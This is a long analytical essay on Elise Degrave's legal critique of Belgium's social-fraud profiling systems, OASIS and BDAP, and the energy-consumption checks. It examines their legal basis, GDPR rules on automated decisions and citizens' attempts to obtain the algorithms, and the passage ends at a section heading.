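# Elise Degrave on algorithms in public administration: legal basis, transparency and judicial review

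## Who is Elise Degrave, and which government systems does she write about?

Elise Degrave is a professor of law at the University of Namur in Belgium, where she directs the e-government research team. She studies what the Belgian state does with the data its citizens have to give it, especially how authorities use algorithms to choose which people and companies to check for fraud. She calls the use of algorithms to carry out public action "algorithmic governance". She calls a government that works through databases and websites the "digital State".

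The subtitle of her 2014 book, *L'e-gouvernement et la protection de la vie privée*, lists legality, transparency and control, which she has demanded ever since. *The Use of Secret Algorithms to Combat Social Fraud in Belgium* (2020) applies these demands to OASIS, a data warehouse the Belgian social inspectorates use to look for fraud. In *Transparence des algorithmes du secteur public* (2023), she asks whether a citizen can obtain the algorithms themselves. Her 2024 book, *L'État numérique et les droits humains* ("The Digital State and Human Rights"), covers public services generally, and she presents the book in English in *Politicizing the Digital World* (2025).

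Degrave divides the digital State into a front office and a back office, most plainly in *Ce que le numérique fait à l'Etat et à nos droits* (2025), which she wrote for the quarterly of a Brussels anti-poverty federation. The front office is where citizens deal with officials, at a counter or, increasingly, on a screen. The back office consists of the databases on health, family, work, housing and cars, and the data exchanged between them. On the front-office side, she campaigns for a constitutional right not to use digital services, which she defends at length in *Justice sociale et services publics numériques* (2023).

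The fraud systems are part of the back office. Degrave does not object to much of its work, since the same data exchanges give people pre-filled tax returns and family allowances they never had to apply for. She objects that the state knows a great deal about citizens, who can find out very little about it, and she compares this to a one-way mirror.

### The networked administration

Belgian administrations used to collect information from citizens separately and share none of it, so a person with files at five offices gave the same address five times. Under the once-only principle, after a citizen has given a piece of information to one administration, the others may not ask for it again and must get it from the office that has it. A law of 5 May 2014 requires all federal departments to follow this principle.

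In the 1970s, France planned to share data on that scale through a single database, called SAFARI. By Degrave's account, it dropped the plan largely for fear of data theft, since everything would be in one place. In the 1990s, Belgium instead formed networks of administrations working in the same field, such as health, tax or social security, as Degrave explains in the 2020 article. Within each network, only one administration records each kind of information and is responsible for its accuracy. Its database is the "authentic source" for that information. An office that lacks a piece of data asks a central service integrator, which fetches it from the authentic source and passes it on.

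In social security the integrator is the Crossroads Bank for Social Security, which dates from 1990. In *Balancing fraud analytics with legal requirements* (2022), which drew on 21 interviews with people who work on fraud detection in the federal administration, Simonofski, Tombal and colleagues describe it as a gatekeeper that stores no data itself and checks whether an institution requesting data has a right to it. A committee of inquiry of the French Assemblée nationale heard the head of the Crossroads Bank, Frank Robben, because people in France and elsewhere in Europe regularly cite the institution as an example.

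The social tariff for gas and electricity shows what supporters like about the network, because customers get the discount without filling in a form. Energy suppliers send their customer lists to the federal economics ministry. The ministry finds each customer's number in the National Register and sends the numbers to the Crossroads Bank, which looks up who is entitled to the tariff. The suppliers then receive the list of entitled customers and apply the discount. The checks on fictitious addresses, described below, use nearly the same process.

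Degrave regards this design as an early case of "privacy by design", the idea that builders should make privacy protection part of a system's architecture rather than add it later. The Belgian privacy commission, since renamed the data protection authority, similarly advised against a proposed central database in *Recommandation n° 01/2012* (2012). It preferred to connect existing files, if necessary through a special application against social fraud.

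### How OASIS picks a company

OASIS (Organisation Anti-fraude des Services d'Inspection Sociale) is a data warehouse, a large database that combines data from many sources so that analysts can search them all at once. The European Platform Undeclared Work's factsheet *Social Inspection Services Anti-Fraud Organization (OASIS)* (2025) lists nine feeds: declarations of wages and hours, the start and end dates of jobs, the registers of employers and of building sites, accounts and recoveries, two sets of unemployment records, quarterly VAT returns, and lists of VAT customers and suppliers. OASIS produces 23 alert reports from these data.

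In Degrave's view, this destroys the protection that the network gave, because data once spread over separate administrations are now held in one place. According to the official description, OASIS uses partial data, personal data are entered under a code, and inspectors get full data on a company's staff only when there is a strong suspicion of fraud. This partly answers her objection by limiting who can read the names, but the data are still held together.

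Degrave writes that the selection starts with data matching, in which software compares records from different sources. The software applies rules called alarms, which link particular items of data and go off when the combination looks like fraud. The European Platform Undeclared Work gives some examples: turnover rises while the number of employees falls, staff leave and arrive faster than is normal in the industry, or the wage bill is far from what the employer last declared. In the next step, which Degrave calls data mining, the alarm links the person or company to the profile of a presumed fraudster. This is profiling, automated processing that puts someone in a category to assess or predict behaviour. The system ranks companies by risk, the inspectorate learns the identity of the suspects, and an inspector carries out an inspection, which is the only step that can establish fraud.

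Her introductory example, which she admits is too simple, is John, a 30-year-old university researcher on an average salary. According to the vehicle data he has a new Ferrari, according to the National Register he lives in a wealthy city, and his property tax is high. None of this proves fraud, but John is now in the category of presumed fraudsters and can expect an audit.

In a more realistic case, a company takes on many workers, declares them all, and pays none of the contributions that employers owe to the National Social Security Office (NSSO). By the time the NSSO notices and decides to inspect, the workers have moved, often in large numbers, to another company that does the same. OASIS has one alarm for the mass arrival of workers and another for debts to the NSSO that begin when they arrive. Either can have an innocent explanation, since growing firms hire and struggling firms fall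 behind on payments, but the two together look like a scheme.

Specialists might object to Degrave's use of "data mining", which usually means searching large data sets for patterns not specified beforehand. OASIS did not do this in 2008. The Comité sectoriel de la Sécurité sociale et de la Santé recorded in its *Délibération n° 08/047 du 2 septembre 2008* that the alerts came from inspectors' own expertise and that no data-mining application yet existed to check or correct them. Three universities wanted coded data on about 250,000 employers to add such an application, partly by comparing the alerts with the register of past investigations. In 2011 the federal social security ministry began a project called Data Mentalist, which was to feed inspection results back into the fraud scenarios.

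Degrave claims that powerful calculations took OASIS beyond what inspectors knew. This fits the later ambitions for OASIS better than the early system, which put inspectors' knowledge into code. Even later, the change may have been modest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Fraud Analytics* (2021), Tombal and Simonofski found that humans still proposed the indicators for the social security warehouse.

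The European Platform Undeclared Work calls OASIS very effective because every known case of fraud used to test it set off its indicators. This evidence is incomplete because it leaves out how many honest companies set them off too.

### The energy bills of people on benefits

An unemployed person who lives alone receives more than one who lives with a partner, so some people declare a false household or address. To catch them, a law of 13 May 2016 obliges gas, electricity and water suppliers to report to the Crossroads Bank any customers whose consumption is at least 80 per cent above or below the average for their officially declared household.

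Say the average for a person living alone is 100 units. The supplier reports anyone who used 20 or less, which might mean that nobody really lives there, and anyone who used 180 or more, which might mean that several people do. A customer who used 60 or 150 is not reported. The administration then matches the reported customers against its other records. Those who receive a social benefit fit the profile, which triggers an alert, and a social inspector has to check them.

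Degrave scornfully describes this as counting the showers of the unemployed. She argues that there is no usable average, because consumption depends on insulation, the state of the pipes, and whether people heat as little as they can or spend their days elsewhere to save money. Some people will therefore be checked for no good reason. She also asks why the state reserves such a method for benefit fraud when, she says, pursuing tax fraud would bring in ten times as much.

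The wide band somewhat weakens the first objection, since ordinary differences between homes should mostly fall inside it. But it does little for the poor claimant Degrave has in mind, who hardly heats their home.

### Employers or claimants, 2004 or 2005?

The 2020 article presents the energy checks as a use of OASIS, but not all of Degrave's other texts are consistent with this. In the 2023 article on transparency, she writes that OASIS and its successor identify *employers* suspected of fraud. In *Les droits fondamentaux face aux algorithmes du secteur public* (2023), Degrave, Maertens and Roy write that OASIS detects fraud by benefit *claimants*, and they list the energy checks as a separate system.

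The official descriptions of OASIS mostly concern employers. In 2008 the Comité sectoriel de la Sécurité sociale et de la Santé described inspectors using it to choose which companies to visit. Simonofski and colleagues found that the social security institutions mine data in OASIS to check employers, health institutions and the self-employed, but check claimants mainly by comparing one institution's database directly with another's, looking for benefits that cannot be combined.

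OASIS was built to choose companies, but its indicators were also being extended to claimants. According to the European Platform Undeclared Work, the National Employment Office started a project to spread them to all unemployment offices to curb benefit fraud. The energy data go to the Crossroads Bank, which Degrave says manages OASIS. They are not among the nine feeds on the factsheet, but the latest date on it is 2011, five years before the energy law, so it can't show whether they were added later. It remains uncertain whether household energy data ever entered OASIS or only passed through the Crossroads Bank on the way to a separate check. Degrave's charge that OASIS falls mainly on the poorest rests on OASIS using these data.

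Sources disagree on when OASIS started. The 2020 article gives both 2004 and 2005, while the European factsheet gives 2001, which is when the project began. The Banque Carrefour de la Sécurité Sociale's *Délibération n° 01/06 du 6 mars 2001* concerns a ministry's request to create and run an OASIS database. The Dutch text, from the Kruispuntbank van de Sociale Zekerheid (the same body), names partners including the NSSO and the National Employment Office. It also names the first sectors, which included construction, electrical work, and parks and gardens. A working system seems to have followed in 2004 or 2005, but the official descriptions do not settle which. Either way, OASIS ran for more than a decade before parliament passed the 2018 law apparently meant to cover it.

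### BDAP, the successor

The NSSO's Big Data Analytics Platform (BDAP) has replaced OASIS. Outsiders know little about it, partly because the NSSO has refused to release the formulas. Degrave learned from an internet search that Deloitte Consulting created the tool, and she wonders whether the consultants also decided what counts as a signal of fraud.

The NSSO's methods are clearer from a request it made to the Information Security Committee (Informatieveiligheidscomité), which rules on many data exchanges between Belgian authorities. The committee's *Beraadslaging nr. 24/001 van 6 februari 2024* describes the NSSO's request for the contents of the national business register, with ten years of history, for its own data warehouse. This warehouse is probably BDAP, though this is an inference.

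The NSSO's example is the same kind of scheme Degrave described in 2020, in which linked companies share a pool of workers and leave contributions unpaid. Analysts and experts from the field first choose indicators. Data scientists then write code that combines the register's data on company officers with the NSSO's data on employment and debts. This exposes the network of paper companies and may lead to the organiser. The data scientists also develop predictive models. The work produces result files and network diagrams. A case handler who opens a result file sees only employers with a raised risk, and an inspector investigating one employer can call up the companies connected to it.

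Such data would normally pass through the Crossroads Bank, but the NSSO asked for an exemption because a risk model needs the whole file. The Bank's web service returns data on only one company at a time, with a limit of 80,000 queries a month. The register also holds the names of company officers and the home addresses of some sole traders, so it is not purely commercial. This is a concrete example of Degrave's worry about OASIS. Releasing records one at a time protects the people in them, but it also makes it harder to find patterns across the whole register.

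### Data mining at the tax administration

The federal finance ministry selects files in a similar way, as Simonofski and colleagues describe. Data miners extract data from several sources, prepare them, and run analyses that signal possible fraud. Inspectors add information from elsewhere and decide whether to investigate fully. If they do, they examine the file in depth, using text-mining software for large amounts of unstructured material, and then tell the data miners whether the signal was useful. Staff still spot some cases by hand. Before a project starts, the data miners must state its purpose on a form that the president of the ministry's executive committee approves, and their head reviews the project every three months.

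Customs has gone further. Tombal and Simonofski report a model that uses inspectors' feedback to update itself every day, producing hundreds of updated rules for choosing which goods and businesses to check. People supply the results of past checks and the model infers the rules from them. This is data mining in the full sense, unlike early OASIS, where people wrote the alerts by hand.

In an early piece on tax, from 2014, Degrave and her co-author Lachapelle commented on a Constitutional Court judgment about taxpayers' access to their own data. They criticised the law behind the ministry's data warehouse because it let officials use any data collected for the ministry's "legal missions" without defining the purposes more precisely. Parliament amended the provision in 2018 but kept the phrase.

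## Does fraud profiling have a valid legal basis, and who takes the decision?

Degrave argues that OASIS lacks a proper legal basis, and she suspects that its software takes decisions that the constitution leaves to officials.

The argument about the legal basis starts from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which treats the state's collection, storage and reuse of data about people as an interference with their private life. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 22 of the Belgian Constitution permit such interference only if a "law" provides for it. The Convention does not require that law to be an act of parliament, but Article 22 does, because the Belgian Constitutional Court reads the article as guaranteeing that only an elected assembly can make such rules. Degrave (2024), in *RGPD et pouvoirs publics*, calls this requirement formal legality.

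Substantive legality concerns the content of the act. People must be able to work out from the text, if necessary with legal advice, what will happen to their data. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the European Court listed for the first time what a law on data files must contain. The Constitutional Court and the Council of State, which advises on draft laws and judges disputes with the administration, developed this into a list of "essential elements". In Degrave's summary, parliament itself must decide which institution can access which data, for what purpose and for how long.

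Her 2020 article on OASIS has a longer list than the courts', adding a duty to inform the people concerned and some control over the tool. A law could therefore meet the courts' list without meeting hers.

Degrave values these requirements mainly because they force a public debate. Her example is the Covid-19 vaccination database, which keeps records for 30 years after the injection. She thinks a proper debate would have made members of parliament ask whether this period was proportionate, and would have let the public hear the reasons for it.

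### From no statute to Article 12

According to Degrave, no statute governed OASIS before 2018. A sectoral committee provided some outside supervision, and the government regarded its decisions as democratic because parliament appointed its members. Degrave's case is hard to rebut for this period, because the committee was not an elected assembly and its approval therefore could not satisfy Article 22.

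Article 12 of the law of 5 September 2018 added an Article 5bis to the 1990 law on the Crossroads Bank. Article 5bis does not name OASIS. It allows social security institutions and social inspectorates to gather in a data warehouse "all data necessary" for enforcing labour and social security law, and to use data matching, data mining and profiling there. They may do so to prevent, detect, investigate, prosecute and punish breaches of the social rules, and to collect and recover the money due to them.

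So there is now an act of parliament, but Degrave objects that parliament never really debated the provision, because it was drafted in technical language just before the summer, as part of a long "catch-all" law. The Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Projet de loi instituant le comité de sécurité de l’information* (2018) supports her point about haste. The government filed the bill on 20 June and asked for urgent treatment, and the printed document runs to more than 320 pages. The bill also created the Information Security Committee and limited people's data rights during social, tax and economic inspections.

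The complaint about the hurried vote is a weak legal argument, though. Parliament did vote, and the Constitutional Court generally reviews what a statute provides rather than how carefully members discussed it. The complaint is more useful for explaining why the text is so vague.

### A blank cheque?

The privacy commission (Commission de la protection de la vie privée) made the harshest criticism of Article 12 in its *Avis n° 34/2018 du 11 avril 2018* (2018). The draft it reviewed allowed data warehouses for an effective fight against social fraud, without defining social fraud. In its explanation, the government added that the data could come from any relevant public or private database. The commission replied that the Convention, the Constitution and the GDPR did not allow such a "blank cheque". It found that the draft did not properly state the purposes, the categories of data, the maximum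 storage period or the controller (the body legally responsible for the processing).

Later that month, the Council of State gave its opinion (no. 63.202/2). As Degrave quotes it, the Council said the data warehouse could not be considered insignificant, because it might cover the whole population and use profiling. It therefore wanted parliament to define the essential elements precisely.

Both opinions were about the draft, and the government then changed the text. news.belgium.be's *Création du Comité de sécurité de l'information* (2018) reported that ministers had adapted it to the opinions. Degrave says the changes were slight and mentions only short definitions of data matching and data mining. This undersells them. According to the memorandum that the government attached to the bill, the new version also:

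- named as controller whichever institution carries out the processing in question;
- limited storage to one year after all claims have lapsed and the person has paid everything owed;
- required the controller to list the categories of people who may consult the data, and to bind them to confidentiality.

The final law limits how long data can be stored, though not to a fixed number of years. On these points it is clearly better than the draft, and the "blank cheque" remark no longer fully applies.

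The government conceded little on data and purposes, however. In the memorandum, it presents "all data necessary" as an answer to the request for clearer categories, but the phrase is nearly circular, because it allows the state to enforce social law with whatever data it needs to enforce social law. The government also says that "social fraud" should be read broadly, as any breach of social legislation within the institution's powers. A reader of Article 5bis cannot tell whether the warehouse holds data on their water consumption, their car or the names of their customers. This is a serious defect by Degrave's standard, and probably by the courts' standard too.

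The government had a further defence, which Degrave's 2020 article does not address. Article 22 requires a statute to fix the essential elements, but they need not all be in one provision or even one statute. The government said Article 5bis should be read with the rest of the 1990 law, which regulates how social data circulate and lets people obtain only the data they need for their work, and with the Social Criminal Code, which regulates what inspectors may exchange. This is a reasonable reading of the Constitution. But the provisions cited mostly determine who may receive data and how recipients must treat them, and do little to define the warehouse's purpose.

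### Who fills in the details?

In practice, much of the detail comes from the Information Security Committee, which replaced the sectoral committees. The NSSO applied to this committee in 2024 for its copy of the business register. Simonofski and colleagues explain that an institution must define its purpose beforehand, either in a request to the committee or in a written protocol with the body supplying the data. They regard this as a partial remedy for the vague law.

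The proportionality check has some effect. One institution asked for the IP addresses of people applying for a benefit, to find out whether they were really in Belgium, and was refused because the request was disproportionate. There is also a practical case for leaving details until after the law is passed. Investigators often have only a broad idea of the fraud at the start, and a legislature would struggle to list every type of data they might need.

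The Commission de la protection de la vie privée had already rejected this solution in 2018, saying that the committee's decisions were useful but could not make up for a poor statute. The Constitutional Court took a similar view in September 2022 and June 2023, in cases about vaccination data. An agreement between Belgium's governments had let the committee decide who would receive the data. The Court found this unconstitutional because the committee's decisions bound third parties, yet no law limited its discretion and parliament had no control over it.

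Other critics doubted the committee's independence. Simonofski and colleagues report that some members also held posts in the administrations whose requests they judged, and that the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Belgium. A private member's bill in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives proposed to abolish the committee, as about twenty data protection experts had demanded in the newspaper *Le Soir* in May 2021.

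Parliament kept the committee but amended its powers in November 2023. Under the new wording, the committee's decisions have a "limited and technical" scope and only describe how essential elements fixed in the underlying laws apply to a particular case. People can challenge these decisions before the Council of State, which in June 2024 annulled one that allowed health data to go to the NSSO. Degrave wonders whether the amendment will change much, since many of the underlying laws do not fix those essential elements.

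The two judgments and the amendment concern the committee's powers, not the validity of Article 5bis, which remains undecided. But they make Article 5bis harder to defend. If the committee may only apply essential elements already in legislation, the state can no longer rely on it to supply the ones the article leaves out.

### Data given for one purpose and used for another

Degrave also objects that OASIS reuses data people gave an institution for another purpose, such as receiving a benefit. The state now uses that data to profile them without telling them.

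Under the GDPR, personal data may be put to a new use if that use is compatible with the original one. The controller has to consider, among other things, how the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. Paying someone a benefit and checking them for signs of fraud are linked, but the consequences are very different. The state can avoid this test if the person consents or if a necessary and proportionate law provides for the new use.

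The state has such a law in Article 5bis, so this objection largely depends on whether that article is good enough. If it is, the reuse is probably lawful. If it is not, the state has to show compatibility, which looks difficult for a warehouse that combines data from so many sources.

Article 13 of the 2018 draft went further. It would have let the institutions reuse any personal data they held for any other legal task, which the privacy commission considered a breach of the GDPR.

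### Is a suspicion already a decision?

Degrave's second argument would hold even if the statute were perfect. Article 33 of the Constitution provides that all powers emanate from the Nation and that the authorities must exercise them as the Constitution lays down. Belgian lawyers derive from this that an authority must carry out its own tasks and use its own judgment. Degrave concludes that an authority may not hand a decision to an algorithm, just as it may not hand one to another body without permission.

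Degrave accepts that OASIS imposes no penalties, since only an inspection can establish fraud. But someone has to decide to inspect after an alert, and she says that this decision rests largely on a tool the inspectors do not understand. If so, part of the eventual penalty may come from an unconstitutional delegation, though she presents this as an open question.

In support, Degrave cites four cases from 2004 to 2006 in which companies challenged the award of public contracts before the Council of State. They complained that the authority could not explain its choice because it had relied too much on a computer's calculations. The cases show that the problem is older than OASIS, but she reports only what the companies alleged, not whether they won. Awarding a contract is also a final decision with a winner and losers, whereas an inspection may lead to no further action.

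One objection to the delegation argument is that a worker's complaint can also lead to an inspection, yet nobody would say that the worker took the decision. Whether the comparison holds depends on whether the inspector can question the source. An inspector can ask a worker for details and decide that the story is unconvincing, but has much less to judge when a risk score comes from a system whose workings are unknown.

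The interviews by Simonofski and colleagues suggest that Degrave overstates the inspectors' ignorance, at least for OASIS. Officials said they could explain the results because people had devised the indicators. At the tax administration, investigators often test only some of the suspicious cases before deciding whether to pursue more. Simonofski and colleagues warn that officials have told the public little about this, so outsiders should treat the account with care. They also fear that, after staff cuts, the remaining inspectors will have quotas to meet and no time to question the algorithm's results. Degrave's premise may fit the NSSO's newer predictive models better than it fitted OASIS.

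Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Degrave argues that labelling a person a potential fraudster is itself a decision, which the algorithm takes alone. Without that label there would be no inspection, and therefore no penalty. She asks whether the penalty therefore breaches Article 22, but does not answer the question.

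Tombal and Simonofski also think the label could count as an automated decision, with the opening of an investigation as its legal effect. Although humans wrote the indicators, the decision about a particular person is still automated if software applies them to that person and no one looks at the result.

A much clearer example, which Degrave does not concentrate on, is the automatic check that institutions run before paying some benefits. They compare their records to look for an obstacle, such as a salary paid to someone claiming unemployment benefit. Simonofski and colleagues found that some of these checks involve no human. The rule is simple and a human can easily review the result on request, but a blocked payment affects a claimant far more directly than being placed on a list of suspects.

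### What the SCHUFA judgment changes

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a comparable problem in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A person who had been unable to get a loan asked for more information about their score, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers took the decisions.

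The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse the loan almost every time. The EU judges feared a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the bank could not explain how SCHUFA had reached the score. They also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if the person has not objected.

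This helps Degrave considerably. The state can no longer answer her simply by saying that a human acts after the computer does.

This does not necessarily make every fraud alert unlawful. A court would have to determine how heavily the inspectorates rely on the alerts. Simonofski and colleagues report that data mining produces about 80 per cent of VAT fraud cases and about 20 per cent of direct income tax cases. These figures show what share of investigations began with an alert, but applying the SCHUFA test requires knowing what share of alerts lead to an investigation. The energy checks look more vulnerable than OASIS on this point, since Degrave says that an inspector has to check everyone flagged.

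An inspection also affects a person differently from a refused loan. The refusal is a definite loss, while an inspection is a burden and can be frightening but may end without any finding. The Court did not decide whether being selected for an inspection is a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply. The GDPR also does not protect companies as such, so many alerts from OASIS, which mainly selects employers, fall outside Article 22, although sole traders and benefit claimants can rely on it.

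Finally, Article 22 allows automated decisions that national law authorises, if that law contains suitable safeguards. The state would presumably cite Article 5bis, which expressly allows profiling. In SCHUFA the Court said that the safeguards must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The protections the government said it added in 2018 mainly concern who can see the data and for how long. The state could reply that the inspection brings in a human and lets the suspect respond. But people are not told about an alert if the investigation finds no fraud, so an innocent person may be flagged repeatedly without ever getting a chance to object.

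## What should authorities disclose and explain about their algorithms?

Degrave's demand for openness follows from her other complaints, because people cannot object to a profile they have never heard of. It also comes from her experience researching OASIS. She found the name by chance while studying the data protection authority's decisions, then spent years trying to learn more. She writes in the 2020 article that this made her feel like an investigative journalist.

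### The search for OASIS

In 2011 Degrave used the right of access to administrative documents to request papers behind a decision of the sectoral committee for social security. The committee's president refused in August, on the ground that the document could be a "source of misunderstanding". The law allows refusal on this ground only for unfinished or incomplete documents, according to the consolidated text of the *Loi relative à la publicité de l'administration* (1994) in Wallex, Wallonia's database of legislation. It is therefore an odd reason to withhold a document that a committee has already used to take a decision.

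She turned to CADA, the federal commission that gives opinions on such refusals. In opinion 2011-309 of 10 October 2011, CADA replied that the transparency rules did not apply because the body she had asked was not an administrative authority. CADA therefore did not need to consider whether the document would mislead anyone.

Officials told Degrave that their department was not responsible, that they did not know the subject, or that the file had gone elsewhere. She eventually learned how the system worked from two civil servants who spoke in confidence. After the 2018 law she tried again, and in July 2020 the Crossroads Bank sent her to a web page that, she says, had nothing to do with OASIS. The only public information she found was another page on the Bank's site, which praised OASIS's success in catching fraud. She never obtained a full list of the data, a clear list of purposes, the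 algorithms or an explanation of the alarms.

Some of this was public, in the sectoral committee's 2008 decision and the European factsheet. But a citizen would have to know where to look, and neither document is a complete or current account of the system.

### CADA's opinion of July 2023

In April 2023 a woman Degrave calls Madame X asked the NSSO for a full or partial copy of the algorithms in OASIS and its successor BDAP, along with related documents. The NSSO withheld the documents containing the mathematical formulas, citing the exception for a federal economic or financial interest, in this case its own interest in receiving the contributions employers owe. The other documents either did not exist or were rather general or dense.

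CADA answered in opinion 2023-104 of 13 July 2023. Article 32 of the Constitution gives everyone a right to consult administrative documents, which the law defines as any information, in any form, that an administrative body holds. The NSSO had acknowledged that it held documents containing the formulas, so the right of access applied to them in principle. CADA did not state outright that an algorithm is an administrative document, but Degrave thinks this follows from its reasoning. She cites the *Antoun* judgment of 2001, in which the Council of State had already treated the source code of electronic voting software as an administrative document.

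The right of access comes with a right to an explanation. The authority must explain the contents of a particular document in simple language, but CADA noted that it need not provide information beyond what the document contains. This seriously limits the right. If the NSSO holds a file of formulas but no record of why they were chosen, a citizen can ask it to explain what the formulas do but not the reasons for choosing them.

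CADA then rejected the NSSO's reasons as too vague. An authority may invoke the financial exception, but it must show concretely how releasing the information would cause the damage. Otherwise, CADA reasoned, any authority could refuse to release any formula on abstract grounds. The Constitutional Court has since similarly held that exceptions in general must be justified and interpreted strictly, in a March 2025 judgment quoted by Belgium's Council of State (Conseil d'État, 2025).

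Degrave sees a useful side effect in requiring the NSSO to give concrete reasons for a refusal, because it can hardly do so without explaining, at least partly, how the algorithm works. The office would also have to release any part of a document that no exception covers, such as the author's name.

Madame X still had not obtained the formulas, though. CADA found the NSSO's reasons for refusing inadequate, but it did not find that disclosure would be harmless. The NSSO could therefore refuse again with better reasons or on another ground. The exception for investigating and prosecuting offences seems to fit better than the one for public finances. Copyright could also limit disclosure, since Deloitte Consulting built BDAP under a contract worth €6.75 million. If Deloitte holds the copyright, Wallex's text requires the company's permission for a copy, but not for an on-site inspection or an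 explanation.

CADA also has no power to issue orders. After receiving an opinion, the authority has fifteen days to reconsider. If it does not reply, the law treats this as a second refusal, which the applicant can contest only before the Council of State. In November 2023 Degrave wrote that, to her knowledge, the NSSO had not yet acted on the opinion. It remains unclear whether the NSSO ever answered.

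Frieda Gijbels and other members of Belgium's Chamber of Representatives filed a bill in January 2025 to give CADA binding powers. The transparency group Cumuleo had pointed out at a 2023 hearing that the equivalent commissions in Belgium's regions and communities already had such powers. The bill would also extend the transparency law to Smals, the non-profit organisation that provides computing for the social security institutions. Including Smals could matter as much as the binding powers if it holds documents that the institutions do not.

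### The missing impact assessment

Madame X had also asked for the data protection impact assessment, a document in which an organisation examines the risks of data processing before starting it. The NSSO replied that none existed for OASIS or BDAP. Degrave finds this alarming, because Article 35 of the GDPR requires such an assessment for extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

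The NSSO could argue that it selects companies, which the GDPR does not protect, but this is weak because its data also cover sole traders and company officers. It could also argue that an alert leads only to an inspection. That argument is weaker here than under Article 22, since Article 35 also applies where a human takes the final decision. Degrave's complaint is therefore among her strongest, and it does not depend on anyone seeing the formulas. An impact assessment would probably have described the purposes, the data and the risk of discrimination in ordinary language, which is most of what she wanted to know.

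### Would disclosure teach employers to cheat?

The NSSO objected mainly that if it published the formulas, employers in high-risk sectors could eventually learn to hide the behaviour it treats as a sign of fraud. Degrave replies that these signs should surely come from the legislation on social fraud. If they do not, she asks who chose them and who can check them.

In her reply, she confuses an offence with the evidence for it. The law requires employers to pay contributions. It does not forbid a company to hire forty workers in a month, and parliament would have no reason to mention such hiring in a statute, but an inspector may sensibly treat it as a clue. Police do not publish every clue they look for either. Her question about who chose the signs still matters, though, because the choice determines which law-abiding people the state will suspect.

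How much disclosure helps fraudsters depends on what the state reveals. Suppose the NSSO's system raises an alert when thirty workers arrive from the same company within a month. Fraudsters who know this can move twenty-nine. If they know only that the NSSO looks for mass transfers, they have no number to stay under, and they still have to declare the workers or commit another offence. It therefore makes sense for authorities to publish the purposes, the categories of data and the general kinds of indicator, but withhold thresholds and weights.

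The state has already published a threshold for people on benefits, an 80 per cent deviation in energy use, so a claimant can work out how much water to use to stay within it. This may make the check less effective, but parliament accepted that. The NSSO would have to explain why employers should be told less than claimants. Its objection to disclosure is also weaker for OASIS, which it no longer uses, unless BDAP uses the same alarms.

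Partial publication would address the NSSO's concern fairly well but Degrave's only partly. Citizens would learn whether the state looks at their water bills or nationality, and could debate whether it should. They still could not tell whether a neutral-looking indicator mainly affects one group, because that can depend on the weights and on who gets flagged. To check this, an independent reviewer would have to test the complete system in confidence and publish the results.

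### An identity card for every algorithm

Degrave wants authorities to stop waiting for requests. Everyone is supposed to know the law because the state publishes it, she argues, but nobody can know a hidden algorithm. She therefore proposes active publication, in which each administration puts an "identity card" for every algorithm on its website. In the 2023 article, Degrave lists these fields:

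- the algorithm's name;
- its purpose;
- its legal basis;
- its creators;
- any political instructions given for its design;
- the data to which it applies;
- the way it works;
- its formula.

The last field, the formula, is the problematic one. Earlier in the same article, Degrave leaves it off the list. She writes there that non-specialists cannot understand the formula by itself, and that citizens, lawyers in particular, care less about it than about the rest of the card. *Politicizing the Digital World* lists only the algorithm's creators, its purpose, the administrations using it and its name, followed by "and more". By her own reasoning, her proposal would lose little if it dropped the formula for fraud tools, and this would remove most of the NSSO's objection.

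The field for political instructions is the most original, because it treats the algorithm as policy. A minister who tells developers to concentrate on single parents has made a political choice, and voters may want to know about it. But the 2024 reform of the transparency law could limit this disclosure, because it added an exception for documents in which ministers and their advisers discuss how to carry out a political strategy. An instruction sent to the NSSO might fall outside the exception, but the exception would probably cover the discussion that produced it.

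Degrave cites as a model Amsterdam's online public register of the algorithms the city uses. She expects a Belgian equivalent to save officials from answering individual requests and to give a parliamentary committee something to examine.

### An explanation for the person concerned

Degrave's second demand is that authorities tell people when an algorithm has contributed to a decision about them. This is because a public card describes a system in general, while a person who loses a benefit also needs to know what the system did in their case.

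She admires the French rules on this. Under a decree of 14 March 2017, someone who has received an individual decision based on algorithmic processing can ask for:

- the degree to which the processing contributed to the decision, and how;
- the data processed and their sources;
- the parameters and their weighting;
- the operations the processing carried out.

The Défenseur des droits (2025), the French ombudsman, explains that under French law these duties apply even when an algorithm only helps an agency make an individual decision, and whether or not it processes personal data. The state could not avoid them by arguing that a human made the final decision, and companies could use the rules too.

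The French rules would help less with fraud alerts. French law lets authorities withhold this information where disclosure would harm the search for offences, and a fraud service would rely on that exception. The rules may also work poorly in practice. In *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*, an empirical study, Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) call the right of access to information on algorithms ineffective. Belgium would therefore need to do more than copy the text of the French decree.

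Belgian law already provides part of what Degrave wants through the duty to give reasons, which requires an authority to state the legal and factual grounds for a decision about someone. Degrave and colleagues argue that authorities cannot fulfil this duty when their algorithms are secret. Citizens must be able to understand the grounds and officials must be able to explain them, and both are difficult if the authority has not disclosed that it used an algorithm.

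The argument works well for an automatic block on a benefit, where the match between two databases is the reason, but less well for an inspection. The duty to give reasons applies to decisions that have legal effects, such as a fine, and a fine is based on what the inspector found. An inspectorate could therefore give complete reasons for the fine without mentioning the alert that prompted the inspection. Degrave's separate duty to notify people would fill this gap if it also covered the choice of whom to inspect.

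A firm flagged by an algorithm can use an explanation such as "you were selected because your debts began to rise in the month these workers arrived". Releasing source code would not give people this explanation, because most citizens cannot read code. In a machine-learning system, much of the behaviour also depends on values learned from data, so even a programmer with the code may be unable to say why the system flagged a particular firm.

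### A clause in the 2024 law

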